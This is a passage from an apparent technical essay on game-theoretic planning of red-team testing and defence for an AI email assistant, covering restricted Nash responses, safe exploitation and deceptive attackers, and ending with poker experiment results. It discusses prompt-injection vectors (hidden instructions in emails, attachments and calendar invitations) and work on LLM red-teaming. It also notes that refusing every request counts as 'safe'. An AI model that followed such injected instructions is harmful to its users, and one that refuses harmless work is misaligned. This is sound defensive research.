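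The bank tests use secrecy to handle the risk of tuning. Under the EU rules, a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the staff who defend its systems learn of it only after the active phase ends. Because those staff cannot prepare for the test specifically, an auditor can rely more heavily on what is already known about the firm's weaknesses.

The reverse assignment is a reasonable way to plan an audit, but it does not answer the question most people have about an AI system. The auditor's 80% is a rate of successful audits, not of break-ins to a customer's mailbox, which depends on who attacks the mailbox and how. The uncertainty is also mostly about the attackers, because an evaluator can examine and test the developer's system but cannot examine next month's attackers.

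A red team that only maximises its success against one fixed defence also tends to repeat itself. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, cite earlier work in which 54.7% of a trained attacker's prompts were about stealing and another 23.1% were about killing. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when they trained attackers against a single defender. This repetition is consistent with game theory, where a best response is often a single move, but hundreds of variations on one successful attack reveal little about the system's other weaknesses.

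A developer may prepare for the test instead of for the attackers, and the reverse assignment does draw attention to this problem. If the replayed attacks are public and the developer has trained on them, the breach rate under replay will be lower than the rate against similar attacks in the wild. An evaluator can reduce this problem by keeping part of the log secret. With that precaution, it makes more sense to keep the developer as the defender and the red team as the restricted opponent.

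### When known and new attacks compete

An RNR is useful only if preparing for known attacks leaves the defender less prepared for new ones. Several formal models of language-model safety do not have this trade-off.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, describe a game with a fixed order of moves. The attacker sends a prompt, and the defender reads it and then chooses an answer. Let r(x, y) be the defender's payoff for giving answer y to prompt x, and let d(x) be the answer that the defender's strategy gives. If the attacker sends prompt x with probability σ₂(x), the defender's expected result is

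Σ σ₂(x) r(x, d(x)), summed over all prompts x.

The defender can maximise each term separately by choosing the best answer to each prompt. The attacker's probabilities affect how much each term counts, but not which answer is best. A defender who always gives the best answer therefore has the highest possible gain against the known population and zero exploitability. No such strategy exists in rock-paper-scissors, because the defender must choose without seeing the attacker's move.

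When this condition holds, every RNR with p between 0 and 1 has both the maximum gain and zero exploitability, so the choice of p within that range hardly matters. Setting p = 1 is still risky because a best response to the known population can give any answer to prompts that population never sends.

Wen and colleagues also assume that every prompt has a refusal or other safe fallback with a payoff of at least zero. They define an answer as safe if its payoff is at least zero, so a defender who always chooses the best answer is always safe. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for an ordinary equilibrium. If some prompt produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. Therefore, no prompt produces an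 unsafe answer at equilibrium.

A defender that refuses every request also gives only safe answers in this sense, so neither theorem guarantees a useful system. To avoid this in training, Liu and colleagues have the attacker rewrite harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and reward the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless one. Wen and colleagues also penalise refusals of safe requests.

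Once the defender is penalized for refusals, it matters whether it can tell an attack from an honest request. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also argue that the defender's problem can be solved separately for each prompt, regardless of the attacker's strategy. But their solution depends on the original request and whether it was harmful, as well as on the rewritten prompt that the defender sees. If a harmful request and a harmless one can be rewritten into the same prompt, the defender has to give both the same answer. The best answer then depends on how often each occurs, which attackers partly control.

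Suppose the email assistant receives 1,000 honest invoices, 1,000 honest job applications and 30 attacks a week. All the attacks currently look like invoices, and the assistant cannot distinguish them from the honest ones. Blocking an honest message counts as a loss of 1 unit for the company, and a successful attack counts as a loss of 100.

| Policy | Weekly cost if all attacks are invoices | Weekly cost if attackers choose the worst disguise |
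|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Block invoices | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Block invoices and job applications | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Blocking only invoices is the best response to the known attacks, and blocking both is the equilibrium strategy. The RNR switches from blocking both to blocking only invoices at p = 2/3. If the assistant could recognise the attacks, it could block all 30 in either disguise without turning away anyone else. Better detection can therefore remove the conflict between defending against known attacks and defending against new ones, as well as lower the breach rate.

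A conflict can also come from limited capacity. Paulus and colleagues' argument applies to a defender with a separate answer for every possible prompt. A real language model answers all prompts with the same weights, so training it to resist one attack may change its answers to others, for better or worse. The limit is more obvious when a company has people review risky actions. If the reviewers can check 50 actions a day, each check of a familiar trick leaves one fewer for something new.

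The email company has two weeks before its release, so it also faces the most common constraint, limited time to find and fix weaknesses.

### Dividing ninety hours of testing

Suppose the company's testers have 90 hours in total, and that the attacks fall into three families: instructions hidden in the text of an email, in an attachment, or in a calendar invitation. The testers look for weaknesses and fix the ones they find. After h hours of work on a family, the chance that an attack from it gets through is

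exp(−h/30).

Without defensive work on a family of attacks, every attack in that family succeeds. After 30 hours of work on the family, 37% succeed, and after 60 hours, 14% do. Work on one family does not help against the others. According to the log, 70% of attacks use email text, 20% use attachments and 10% use calendar invitations. This mix is the known population, q.

The safest plan is to spend 30 hours on each family. An attack then has a 36.8% chance of success, whichever family the attackers choose. Any other plan gives some family fewer than 30 hours and leaves a higher breach rate there, so 36.8% is the lowest breach rate the defender can guarantee.

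Against the known population, each hour should go where it prevents the most breaches. An extra hour on a family reduces the average breach rate in proportion to q × exp(−h/30), where q is that family's share of attacks. The best plan makes this quantity equal for all three families. Solving for the hours gives

h = 30 + 30 ln(q/g),

where g is the geometric mean of the three shares, about 0.241. The testers should spend 62.0 hours on email text, 24.4 on attachments and 3.6 on calendar invitations. This lowers the average breach rate to 0.266, but a calendar attack now succeeds 88.7% of the time.

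The formula gives the RNR when q is replaced with the overall mix of attacks in the restricted game. At p = 0.8, the known population supplies 56% of all attacks as email text, 16% as attachments and 8% as calendar invitations. The free attacker controls the other 20%. Email text is now the best-defended family, so the free attacker avoids it. Putting everything into calendar invitations would not be an equilibrium, because the defender would move hours there and attachments would become the weakest point. In equilibrium, the free attacker puts 6 of its 20 percentage points into attachments and 14 into calendar invitations, which makes the overall mix 56/22/22. The formula then gives 48.7, 20.7 and 20.7 hours.

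| Plan | Hours (email text, attachments, calendar) | Average breach rate, known population | Worst breach rate | Average if the mix becomes 10/20/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours (p below about 0.48) | 30, 30, 30 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| RNR, p = 0.6 | 37.4, 26.3, 26.3 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.403 |
| RNR, p = 0.8 | 48.7, 20.7, 20.7 | 0.289 | 0.502 | 0.472 |
| RNR, p = 0.95 | 57.8, 20.2, 12.1 | 0.271 | 0.669 | 0.585 |
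| Best response (p = 1) | 62.0, 24.4, 3.6 | 0.266 | 0.887 | 0.722 |

The RNR at p = 0.8 has a gain of 0.079 and an exploitability of 0.134, while the best response has a gain of 0.102 and an exploitability of 0.519. The RNR thus achieves about 78% of the possible gain with 26% of the best response's exploitability. The last step, from p = 0.95 to p = 1, is a particularly poor trade-off because it lowers the average breach rate by half a percentage point but raises the worst breach rate by about 22 points.

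Equal hours remain the best plan until p reaches about 0.48, for the same reason that uniform play did in rock-paper-scissors. At that point 0.7p = 1/3, so the known population's email attacks alone make up a third of all attacks, and the free attacker can no longer even out the mix. Above that point, the hours change gradually with p because the breach rates are smooth curves, whereas the strategies in rock-paper-scissors jumped from one to another. A company can therefore choose p to get any exploitability between 0 and 0.519.

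A manager without game theory might choose a plan halfway between the safe plan and the best response, which gives 46.0, 27.2 and 16.8 hours. The average breach rate would again be 0.289, but the worst would be 0.571, compared with 0.502 for the RNR. The halfway plan gives attachments more time than calendar invitations because they are more common in the log. The RNR treats the two equally because a free attacker would target the weaker one.

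The last column of the table shows what happens if the company's model is badly wrong and the shares of calendar invitations and email text are swapped. Equal hours would have been best, and the best response is much worse than the RNR. With smaller errors, an RNR can still do better than equal hours. The RNR for p = 0.8 does so whenever email text makes up more than 44% of attacks, however the rest divide between the other two families. If the true mix is 50/30/20, its average breach rate is 0.350, while the best response's is 0.374, slightly worse than that of equal hours.

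The choice of plan matters less when there is more time. With 180 hours, every plan in the table gets another 30 hours per family, which cuts every breach rate to 37% of its previous value. The worst breach rate falls from 0.887 to 0.326 under the best response and from 0.368 to 0.135 under equal hours, the safe plan. The best response is still about 2.4 times as vulnerable, but the gap has shrunk from 52 to 19 percentage points.

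### What p stands for

The most direct interpretation of p is a share of traffic. With p = 0.8, the company expects 80% of next month's attacks to follow the known mix and prepares for the other 20% to be as damaging as possible. But p can also stand for confidence in the model, so that the company sees an 80% chance that next month's attacks will look like the log and a 20% chance that they will all be something else. Johanson and colleagues support both interpretations when they introduce the method, because they begin with a player who does not fully trust a model and then turn this doubt into a share of hands.

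Both interpretations lead to the same plan, because the expected result is a plain average. At p = 0.8, the RNR's breach rate in the restricted game is

0.8 × 0.289 + 0.2 × 0.502 = 0.332.

Equal hours give 0.368 and the best response gives 0.390, so a company that is 80% sure of its model would do better to ignore it than to trust it completely.

The company's experience, however, depends on what p means. If p is a share of traffic, the company should expect at most about 33% of attacks to succeed each month. If p is confidence, 29% will probably succeed, but there is a one-in-five chance of a month in which up to 50% do. The second situation may be harder to survive, but the company can learn from it. A few days of unfamiliar attacks would show that the model was wrong, and the testers could change their plan, whereas a constant 20% share of new attacks gives no such signal.

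The two kinds of p also need different evidence. To estimate a share, the company could build its model from January's attacks and count how many of February's fit it. The result depends on how it counts, since one attacker who tries 400 variations could count as 400 new attacks or as one. To estimate a confidence level, the company would need a longer record of how often the whole pattern of attacks has changed abruptly. Few companies have been running AI agents long enough to have one.

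A third option is to treat p as a setting the company chooses, without claiming it is a probability. This is close to Hodges and Lehmann's approach, which starts from a limit on the maximum risk. A company willing to accept a worst-case breach rate of 0.5 would set p to about 0.79, whatever it believed about the log. It would not have to justify a guess about next month's attackers, but its choice of p would depend heavily on having the right worst-case figure.

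People may choose such a split for other reasons. Liu and colleagues passed half of their training prompts to the defender unchanged and let the attacker rewrite the other half, which resembles a restricted game with p = 0.5. They wanted to give the defender a balanced mix of ordinary and adversarial prompts. The unchanged half also contained plain requests, both harmful and harmless, rather than recorded attacks.

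### What the model takes for granted

The testing example assumed that the population is known accurately, the payoffs are known and opposed, the worst case can be computed, and the list of possible attacks is complete. For a real company, each of these assumptions is unlikely to hold fully.

The log is a biased sample because it contains only the attacks that someone noticed. Suppose the company detects 90% of attacks that use email text, 50% of those that use attachments and only 10% of those that use calendar invitations. A log with a 70/20/10 mix would then come from a true mix of about 36/18/46. Email text would be below the 44% that the RNR needs, and the plan for p = 0.8 would have an average breach rate of 0.393, worse than equal hours. This bias is especially harmful because the attacks that the log understates are probably also the ones the company defends against worst.

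The example assumed that every breach did the same damage. If a calendar attack did five times as much damage as the others, perhaps because the assistant can make payments when it accepts an invitation, equal hours would no longer be the safest plan. The company would need to spend about 62 hours on calendar invitations and 14 on each of the other families to make the worst-case damage equal across all three. The curve exp(−h/30) is also invented. Real testers do not know in advance how much an hour of work will reduce the breach rate, and one discovery can matter more than a week of routine testing.

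Paulus and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are not zero-sum, but the analysis still holds if the payoffs are not quite opposed. In the invoice and job application example, the attackers gain nothing when the company blocks an honest message. But they cannot affect that loss once the company has chosen its policy, so they still do best by choosing the disguise that hurts the company most.

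In the example, comparing three numbers is enough to find the worst attack, but an evaluator of a real system has to search for it, and the search gives only a lower bound on the true worst-case breach rate. The ECB points out that real attackers may have months to prepare, while the firms that design its test scenarios have limited time and must stay within legal and ethical boundaries. EU rules require at least 12 weeks of active testing, whereas the email company has only two.

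An incomplete search may also distort the comparison between defences. If the red team's search program happens to work poorly against one defence, that defence will look robust to free attackers even if a person could defeat it easily. The evaluator would then underestimate its exploitability more than a competing defence's, and might choose the wrong one.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the list of attacks is complete. Wallace and colleagues, whose program found more successful attacks than the human competitors had, note that people may still find kinds of attack that the program never tried. Suppose there is a fourth way to attack the email assistant that nobody at the company has thought of. No plan in the table allots any time to it, so it always succeeds, and the true worst-case breach rate is 1 for every plan.

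If every plan is equally bad against the worst attack, the plans differ only in how they do against the known population, so the best response to that population is the RNR at any p above 0. Choosing a low p therefore doesn't make the plan more cautious. The best response's exploitability would be zero, because no other plan offers a better guarantee. The company can avoid this result only by setting aside some hours for open-ended searching. It can't use the model to calculate how many, because nobody can draw the breach curve for an attack nobody has thought of.

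## Theory: attackers who adapt, deceive or have aims of their own

The email company's 90-hour plan came from one log and covered one release. Next month the company can plan again with a longer log, but the attackers will also have seen how the first plan worked. Repetition lets a defender correct a bad model, but it also lets attackers influence the evidence behind the next model.

### Adjusting the risk after every round

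A defender who uses the same ε in every round has a problem whether or not the model is right. If it is right, the limit holds back the gain. If it is wrong, the defender can lose ε in every round for as long as the game lasts. McCracken and Bowling therefore let ε change with the results. In their algorithm, Safe Policy Selection (SPS), the defender starts round t with a limit ε(t), plays the ε(t)-safe best response to the current model, sees the opponent's move and updates the model. The next limit is

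ε(t+1) = ε(t) + f(t+1) + V(t) − v₁.

V(t) is what the defender's mixed strategy earns on average against the move the opponent actually made, and v₁ is the value of the game. The limit therefore rises after good rounds and falls after bad ones. The term f(t) is a small allowance the defender receives every round, whatever the result. It must be positive, and its average over all rounds must shrink towards zero. McCracken and Bowling use β/t, where β is the most a player can fall below the value of the game in one round. The first limit, ε(1), is f(1).

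In rock-paper-scissors, β is 1. Suppose the defender's model predicts too much rock and is slow to change, while the real opponent plays scissors every time. In round 1 the limit is 1, so the defender plays paper and loses 1. The limit for round 2 is 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 1/2. The defender now plays rock a quarter of the time and paper three quarters, and loses 1/2 on average, so the limit for round 3 is 1/3. The expected losses continue as 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, and no opponent can do more damage than this.

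To see why, add up the updates over T rounds:

ε(T+1) = f(1) + … + f(T+1) + (total result − T × v₁).

The strategy in round T is ε(T)-safe, so V(T) − v₁ is at least −ε(T), and the update rule then makes ε(T+1) at least f(T+1). Substituting this and rearranging gives

total result − T × v₁ ≥ −(f(1) + … + f(T)).

Dividing by T shows that the average result falls below the value of the game by at most the average of f, which approaches zero. This holds no matter how good the model is or when the opponent changes strategy.

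The defender may still lose points before the limit is reached. In rock-paper-scissors, the total shortfall can be 2.9 points after 10 rounds, or 0.29 per round, and about 7.5 points after 1,000 rounds, or less than 0.01 per round. McCracken and Bowling's tournament matches lasted 1,000 rounds, so the protection had time to work. SPS cut the average loss of a program called RussRocker4 against the strongest entrant from 519 points to 14. The 14-point loss is a little more than 7.5 because the bound applies to expected results and leaves out luck. The rule occasionally interfered with a good model, and one program's average win over the weakest entrant dropped from 803 points to 279.

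They also tried Hedge, an established algorithm. Here it chose at random between the modelling program's move and uniform play, and raised the odds of whichever had done better. It significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger programs, which SPS had not done. Like the coin-toss mix, Hedge can only combine the two strategies it starts with.

A security team gets far fewer rounds than a game-playing program. Suppose the email company makes a new 90-hour plan every month and its earlier work gives no lasting protection. Equal hours guarantee a breach rate of 36.8%, so β is 0.632. If the attackers found the weakest family of attacks every month, SPS could allow an average breach rate of 53% over the first year. That average would take most of a decade to fall below 40%. McCracken and Bowling also point out that their guarantee fails when an action has effects beyond its immediate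 reward. For example, a breach in which the attacker steals a password makes the next month's attacks easier.

### Gifts

From the first round, SPS risks earning less than the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that McCracken and Bowling conjectured that every method of exploiting an opponent must take this risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015; conference version 2012) showed that some methods can avoid it if the opponent makes the right kind of mistake.

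They call such a mistake a gift, meaning a play that lets an equilibrium strategy earn more than the value of the game. One of their algorithms plays an equilibrium strategy until the opponent gives a gift, and then starts to exploit the opponent. Damer and Gini (2017) summarise the guarantee in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, saying that the expected loss can never exceed the expected gain already made. In a game where both players move at once, this is the SPS update with f(t) set to zero. The proof above still works and now gives the stronger result that the total expected result never falls below T × v₁, however short the game.

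Suppose rock-paper-scissors also let the opponent pass, which gives the defender half a point. A defender who plays each move a third of the time averages 0 against rock, paper or scissors but earns 0.5 against a pass, so passing is a gift. After one pass the defender has an allowance of 0.5 and can use a 0.5-safe strategy, such as playing rock a quarter of the time and paper three quarters. If the opponent then plays scissors, the defender loses 0.5 on average, which uses up the allowance, and goes back to uniform play. If the opponent plays rock, the defender earns 0.75 on average and the allowance grows to 1.25.

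The allowance has to be based on expected gains, because actual winnings may be luck. Suppose a defender in rock-paper-scissors plays uniformly at random in round 1, then risks the point by playing paper after a win, but plays uniformly again after a draw or a loss. An opponent who always plays scissors wins back every point the defender gained by luck and keeps the points the opponent gained by luck, so the defender loses a third of a point on average over the two rounds.

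Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Uniform play earns 0 whatever the opponent does, so the allowance never rises above zero and the defender must always play uniformly. No other method can depart from uniform play safely either. The defender's expected total is 0 before the first departure, so an opponent who exploits that departure and plays uniformly afterwards makes the total negative in expectation.

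Matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, has the same property. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) calculates how far a player's payoff falls below that of the best response when the player trusts a prediction with probability λ and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. The shortfall is 1 − λ if the prediction is right and 1 + λ if it is exactly wrong. The two always add up to 2, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

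The 90-hour example has no gifts either. With equal hours, every family has the same breach rate, so the company does no better when attackers concentrate on email text than when they spread out. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule would therefore keep the company on equal hours, however unevenly the logged attacks were spread across families.

A real log contains attacks that look like gifts, such as old tricks that almost never work any more. Suppose half of one month's attacks succeed 5% of the time and the rest succeed 36.8% of the time. The average breach rate is then about 21%, which is 16 percentage points better than the guarantee. Under the rule, the company could risk this margin in next month's plan and use the RNR for p = 0.8, whose exploitability is 13 points.

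That calculation is sound only if each weak attack replaced a stronger one. In a game, an opponent who passes gives up a turn, but an attacker can send a thousand worthless emails and still send an effective one. The worthless emails lower the breach rate without preventing any breaches, so a company that counted them as gifts would take more risk than the attacker's mistakes justified. The company would also need to know the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini note that safe exploitation has worked in small games, where players typically know an equilibrium in advance, and that current methods do not scale to games as large as no-limit Texas hold'em.

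### Being taught and then exploited

An opponent who knows how the defender learns can behave predictably on purpose and then change. A defender using fictitious play, the simplest learning method, counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to their frequencies. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock for the first 50 rounds. The defender learns to play paper and wins nearly all of them. The opponent then switches to scissors. After so much rock, paper remains the best response to the recorded frequencies for about another 25 rounds, and the defender loses every one. When the defender finally changes to rock, the opponent can predict this too, because both players have the same record of past moves. The opponent can win almost every remaining round and, in a 1,000-round match, finish about 900 points ahead.

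SPS would prevent most of this damage, but it protects only the value of the game, not the profit made above it. The early wins would raise the defender's limit to more than 50, so the opponent could win back all of those points at full speed. After that the limit would be close to zero, and the defender's expected loss over the match would be at most about 7.5 points.

Damer and Gini tested an opponent that watched for 50 rounds and then played the best response to what it had seen. The algorithms that built up a risk allowance or a level of confidence from past results did not adjust until their predictions changed, because 50 good rounds had given them a large allowance and strong evidence that the opponent was not adapting. An algorithm that made no predictions and kept moving towards whatever was earning more reacted faster.

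One remedy is to cap the allowance. A defender who never lets ε exceed 0.2 can lose at most 0.2 per round after a switch, and the guarantee still holds because the defender risks less than the rule permits. However, the defender also gains less in the good rounds. Discarding old observations sooner also helps the defender notice a change, but it lets an opponent teach a false pattern in fewer rounds.

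In a zero-sum game, an opponent who teaches the defender to expect a certain strategy loses whatever the defender wins in the meantime. An attacker on an email assistant loses almost nothing when an email fails. The attacker may not even need to do the teaching, because thousands of ordinary attackers have already taught the company to expect instructions hidden in email text. A newcomer who guesses this can go straight to calendar invitations, where the best response to the log would let 89% of attacks through. A year of correct predictions is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to raise p.

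### Attackers who hide what they want

Many security models assume that the defender moves first, as in a Stackelberg game, where one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) observes it and responds. If the leader randomises, the follower knows the probabilities but not the outcome. In a security version, the defender assigns guards to targets and the attacker chooses one target. If the defender does not know how much the attacker values each target, it can try several assignments and learn from the attacker's responses.

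In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019), Gan, Guo and colleagues ask what happens if the attacker responds untruthfully. In their example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 if an attack on A succeeds, 1 if an attack on B succeeds, and nothing if the attack fails.

If the attacker is truthful, the defender learns to guard A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. Both targets are then worth 3/4 to the attacker. By the usual convention, the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, so it chooses A and the defender loses 1/4 on average. If the attacker instead behaves as if A were worth only 1, the defender learns to guard each target half the time, and the attacker still chooses A.

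| | Guard on A | Guard on B | Defender's result | Attacker's true result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful attacker | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Attacker pretends A is worth 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |

The attacker doubles their payoff, and the defender cannot detect the lie because an attacker who really valued the two targets equally would behave the same way.

Guarding each target half the time is also the defender's maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result. The defender could have worked it out without observing the attacker. Gan and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind, an attacker can do no better than to mislead the defender into playing a maximin strategy.

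The reason is clearest when the maximin strategy gives every target some protection but none full protection. An attack on any target is then equally bad for the defender, since otherwise the defender would move some protection to the target where an attack would do the most harm. Whatever the attacker pretends, the defender will not accept a worse result than the maximin strategy guarantees, so the target the attacker chooses must have at least as much protection as it would under that strategy. Deception therefore cannot get the attacker a better result than attacking their preferred target under the maximin strategy.

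Gan and colleagues propose that the defender decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attacker it might seem to face. In the example, a defender who seems to be facing an attacker that values A and B equally could guard A 50% of the time and B 49%. An attacker with equal values would then prefer B. The pretender must also attack B to keep up the pretence, and gets about 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by being truthful. Against an attacker who really has equal values, the defender loses only 0.01 by making this change.

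This works if the defender knows that only these two types of attacker exist. Otherwise, the attacker could pretend that A is worth 1.1 and avoid the trap. For any finite list of attacker types, Gan and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds the best set of responses, and no type on the list can gain by lying about itself. For each type, they compare the defender's result with what the defender would get if the attacker were truthful, and they judge the set of responses by the type for which this ratio is lowest. If the list is infinite or unknown, they suggest making the choice between tied targets partly random, so that an attacker who lies cannot count on attacking the target they want.

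In simulations with randomly generated attackers, the defender usually lost very little by ignoring deception. The loss became large when the simulations also included one type whose aims were exactly opposed to the defender's, because every other type could then benefit from imitating it. An attacker with such aims is nearly always plausible in security.

Outside security games, the computation gets harder for the defender (the leader) but stays easy for the attacker (the follower). *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proves that in general Stackelberg games, even a roughly optimal set of responses for the leader is computationally hard to find. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves that the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff,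 and can quickly compute the false payoffs needed. The follower responds well to the strategy it wants the leader to play and as harmfully as possible to every other. In one example, with a particular choice of payoffs, lying raises the follower's payoff from 0.1 to 1 and cuts the leader's from 0.9 to 0.

These results do show a limit to the damage. A deceived leader still gets the maximin payoff, whereas the victim of a sudden switch can do worse. But the limit assumes that the follower keeps up the pretence forever. Gan, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do better by dropping it once the defender has settled on a strategy.

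For the email company, this matters most when it uses the log to infer what attackers want. A group that mainly wants to trigger payments has a reason to attack everything equally, so that the company does not concentrate its reviewers on payments. A single well-funded group could have the patience and discipline to keep up this deception. Unconnected attackers probably could not, because each of them would do better by taking the money now. The company should therefore trust the log more as a record of what many separate attackers do than as evidence of what its most capable opponent wants.

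### When one side's loss is not the other's gain

The game against the attacker who valued target A three times as highly as B was not zero-sum, because the defender valued the two targets equally. Games without the zero-sum restriction are called general-sum games, and in some of them deception can help both sides. Gan, Xu and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to prefer mutual cooperation. The leader then feels safe enough to cooperate, and each player loses 1 instead of 2.

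In a general-sum game, the attack that is best for the attacker may not be the one that hurts the defender most. Damer and Gini's Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety (RSRS) therefore treats the self-interested attacker and the most harmful attacker separately. It assumes that the attacker follows a prediction with probability w, and otherwise sees the defender's strategy and chooses the response that is best for the attacker. The defender maximises the expected result under that assumption, but only among strategies whose worst possible result is within r of the best result the defender can guarantee. The parameter w corresponds to p, and r corresponds to ε.

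Damer and Gini illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors that adds Spock and lizard, so each move beats two others. Both players also gain half a point for some pairs of different moves and lose half a point for the rest, which gives them a small common interest. The prediction is that the opponent will always play rock.

| Player's strategy | Against the predicted opponent | Against an opponent who maximises their own result | Against an opponent who only wants to do harm |
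|---|---|---|---|
| Each move a fifth of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spock 60%, scissors 40% | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.60 |
| Spock 60%, scissors 25%, paper 15% | 0.85 | −0.18 | −0.60 |
| Always Spock | 1.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |

With a loose cap of r = 1.5, the RSRS is the mix of Spock and scissors when w is below 0.6, and always Spock above that. The mix does well because it makes rock one of the opponent's two best replies, so a selfish opponent gains nothing by playing anything else. The table again assumes that the opponent breaks ties in the player's favour. A cap of r = 1 would rule out always playing Spock, however confident the player was.

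The third row shows that the RNR's main guarantee, the highest possible gain for its exploitability, does not carry over to the RSRS. Adding some paper to the mix of Spock and scissors raises the result against the prediction from 0.70 to 0.85 without making the worst case worse. The RSRS forgoes that gain in exchange for a better result against a selfish opponent. The proof of the guarantee in the zero-sum case depended on the free attacker always choosing the reply that was worst for the defender.

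Damer and Gini found that when the original RNR is applied to a general-sum game, putting more weight on the prediction can lower the player's result against that very prediction, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. They also found that a cap on the worst case can stop working if the opponent has a move that gives the player the same terrible result whatever the player does. SPS then plays the best response to the model, as the RNR did when the email company had overlooked a fourth kind of attack.

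*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) assumes instead that the opponent acts in their own interest with some probability and otherwise does the player as much harm as possible. In its example, Chicken, two drivers head for a one-lane bridge. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 10. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time. If the chance that the other driver is out to do harm is below 10%, the player can keep to this strategy, because the opponent swerves slightly more often when acting selfishly, which keeps their overall rate at 90%. Above 10%, the player should always swerve. The same kind of offsetting is why the model had no effect on the RNR in rock-paper-scissors until p reached 2/3.

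If the player has a model of the opponent, that model can replace the harmful part. Ganzfried therefore describes the safe equilibrium as a generalisation of the RNR to games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players. He proves that a safe equilibrium always exists, but that computing one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game, for which no fast general method is known. In the zero-sum case, a linear program was enough. An RSRS is also fast to compute, because its player commits to a strategy that need not be a best response to the opponent.

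In two-player zero-sum games, a player can use any equilibrium strategy without worrying about which one the opponent has chosen. Equilibrium strategies don't give this protection in games like Chicken, which has two equilibria in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves. If each driver picks the equilibrium they prefer, both go straight and crash.

In Ganzfried's version for more than two players, each harmful opponent does the most damage they can given what the others are doing, but this does not cover attackers who plan together. For instance, one attacker might plant a harmless-looking instruction in a calendar invitation and another might send an email that activates it, although neither message would do anything alone.

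A defender can keep the simpler guarantees by counting only its own losses and treating all the attackers as one opponent who wants to maximise them. The limit on exploitability and the proof for SPS still hold, with the guaranteed result in place of the value of the game, because they use only the defender's results. However, this approach makes the defender too cautious. Most people who attack an email assistant probably want money or data, and a company that prepares for someone who would rather delete every file will spend hours on attacks that few of them would make.

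The log can help because it shows how attackers reacted to earlier changes. Damer and Gini set w by comparing two explanations of the opponent's past moves: that the opponent was following the prediction, or that it was choosing the best response to the player's strategy at the time. The email company could make a similar comparison after each release by checking whether attacks shifted towards the families it had neglected. If they did not, the company has some reason to raise p. But the opponent who waited 50 rounds would have passed this test until it switched, so the company should set its worst-case limit separately and not relax it when the log shows no such shift.

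## Poker experiments in which the opponent's strategy was known

When a method for exploiting opponents does badly, the fault may lie in the method or in its model of the opponent. The first experiments with restricted Nash responses (RNRs) largely avoided this problem because the opponents were computer programs, and Johanson and colleagues could watch each one play millions of hands before computing a response. No security team knows its attackers this well, so the results show what RNRs can do under favourable conditions.

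### Seven programs to beat

The game was two-player limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, both players share five public ones, and they bet in fixed amounts over four rounds. Results are in millibets per hand (mb/h), where a millibet is a thousandth of the bet size in the first two rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mb/h, and professionals think a strong player should win at least 50 mb/h. Luck affects results so much that a player who is 10 mb/h better than the opponent needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

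The seven target programs varied in quality. PsOpti4, PsOpti6, S1239, S1399 and S2298 were attempts to approximate an equilibrium strategy, and PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 had together won a computer poker competition in 2006. A60 and A80 were failed attempts to build programs that exploit others, and the right opponent could win more than 1,000 mb/h from either. An eighth program, CFR5, played a near-equilibrium strategy and was the cautious choice.

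To model a target, the team usually had it play 5 million hands against a trivial player that called half the time and raised the other half. This took the target into a wide range of situations. It would have reached many of them too rarely against a near-equilibrium program, and the model would have needed considerably more hands. The team then sorted the cards into groups of similar strength and counted how often the target folded, called or raised in each situation. If a situation had never come up, the model defaulted to a call. A million hands were still enough to compute reasonable responses to the target.

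### What the counter-strategies won

For each target, Johanson and colleagues computed an RNR and a best response to the model. They chose p separately for each RNR so that its exploitability would be close to 100 mb/h. Every counter-strategy then played all seven targets and CFR5 in the full game.

| Target | CFR5 against the target | Best response against the target | Best response, average over all eight opponents | RNR against the target | RNR, average over all eight opponents |
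|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

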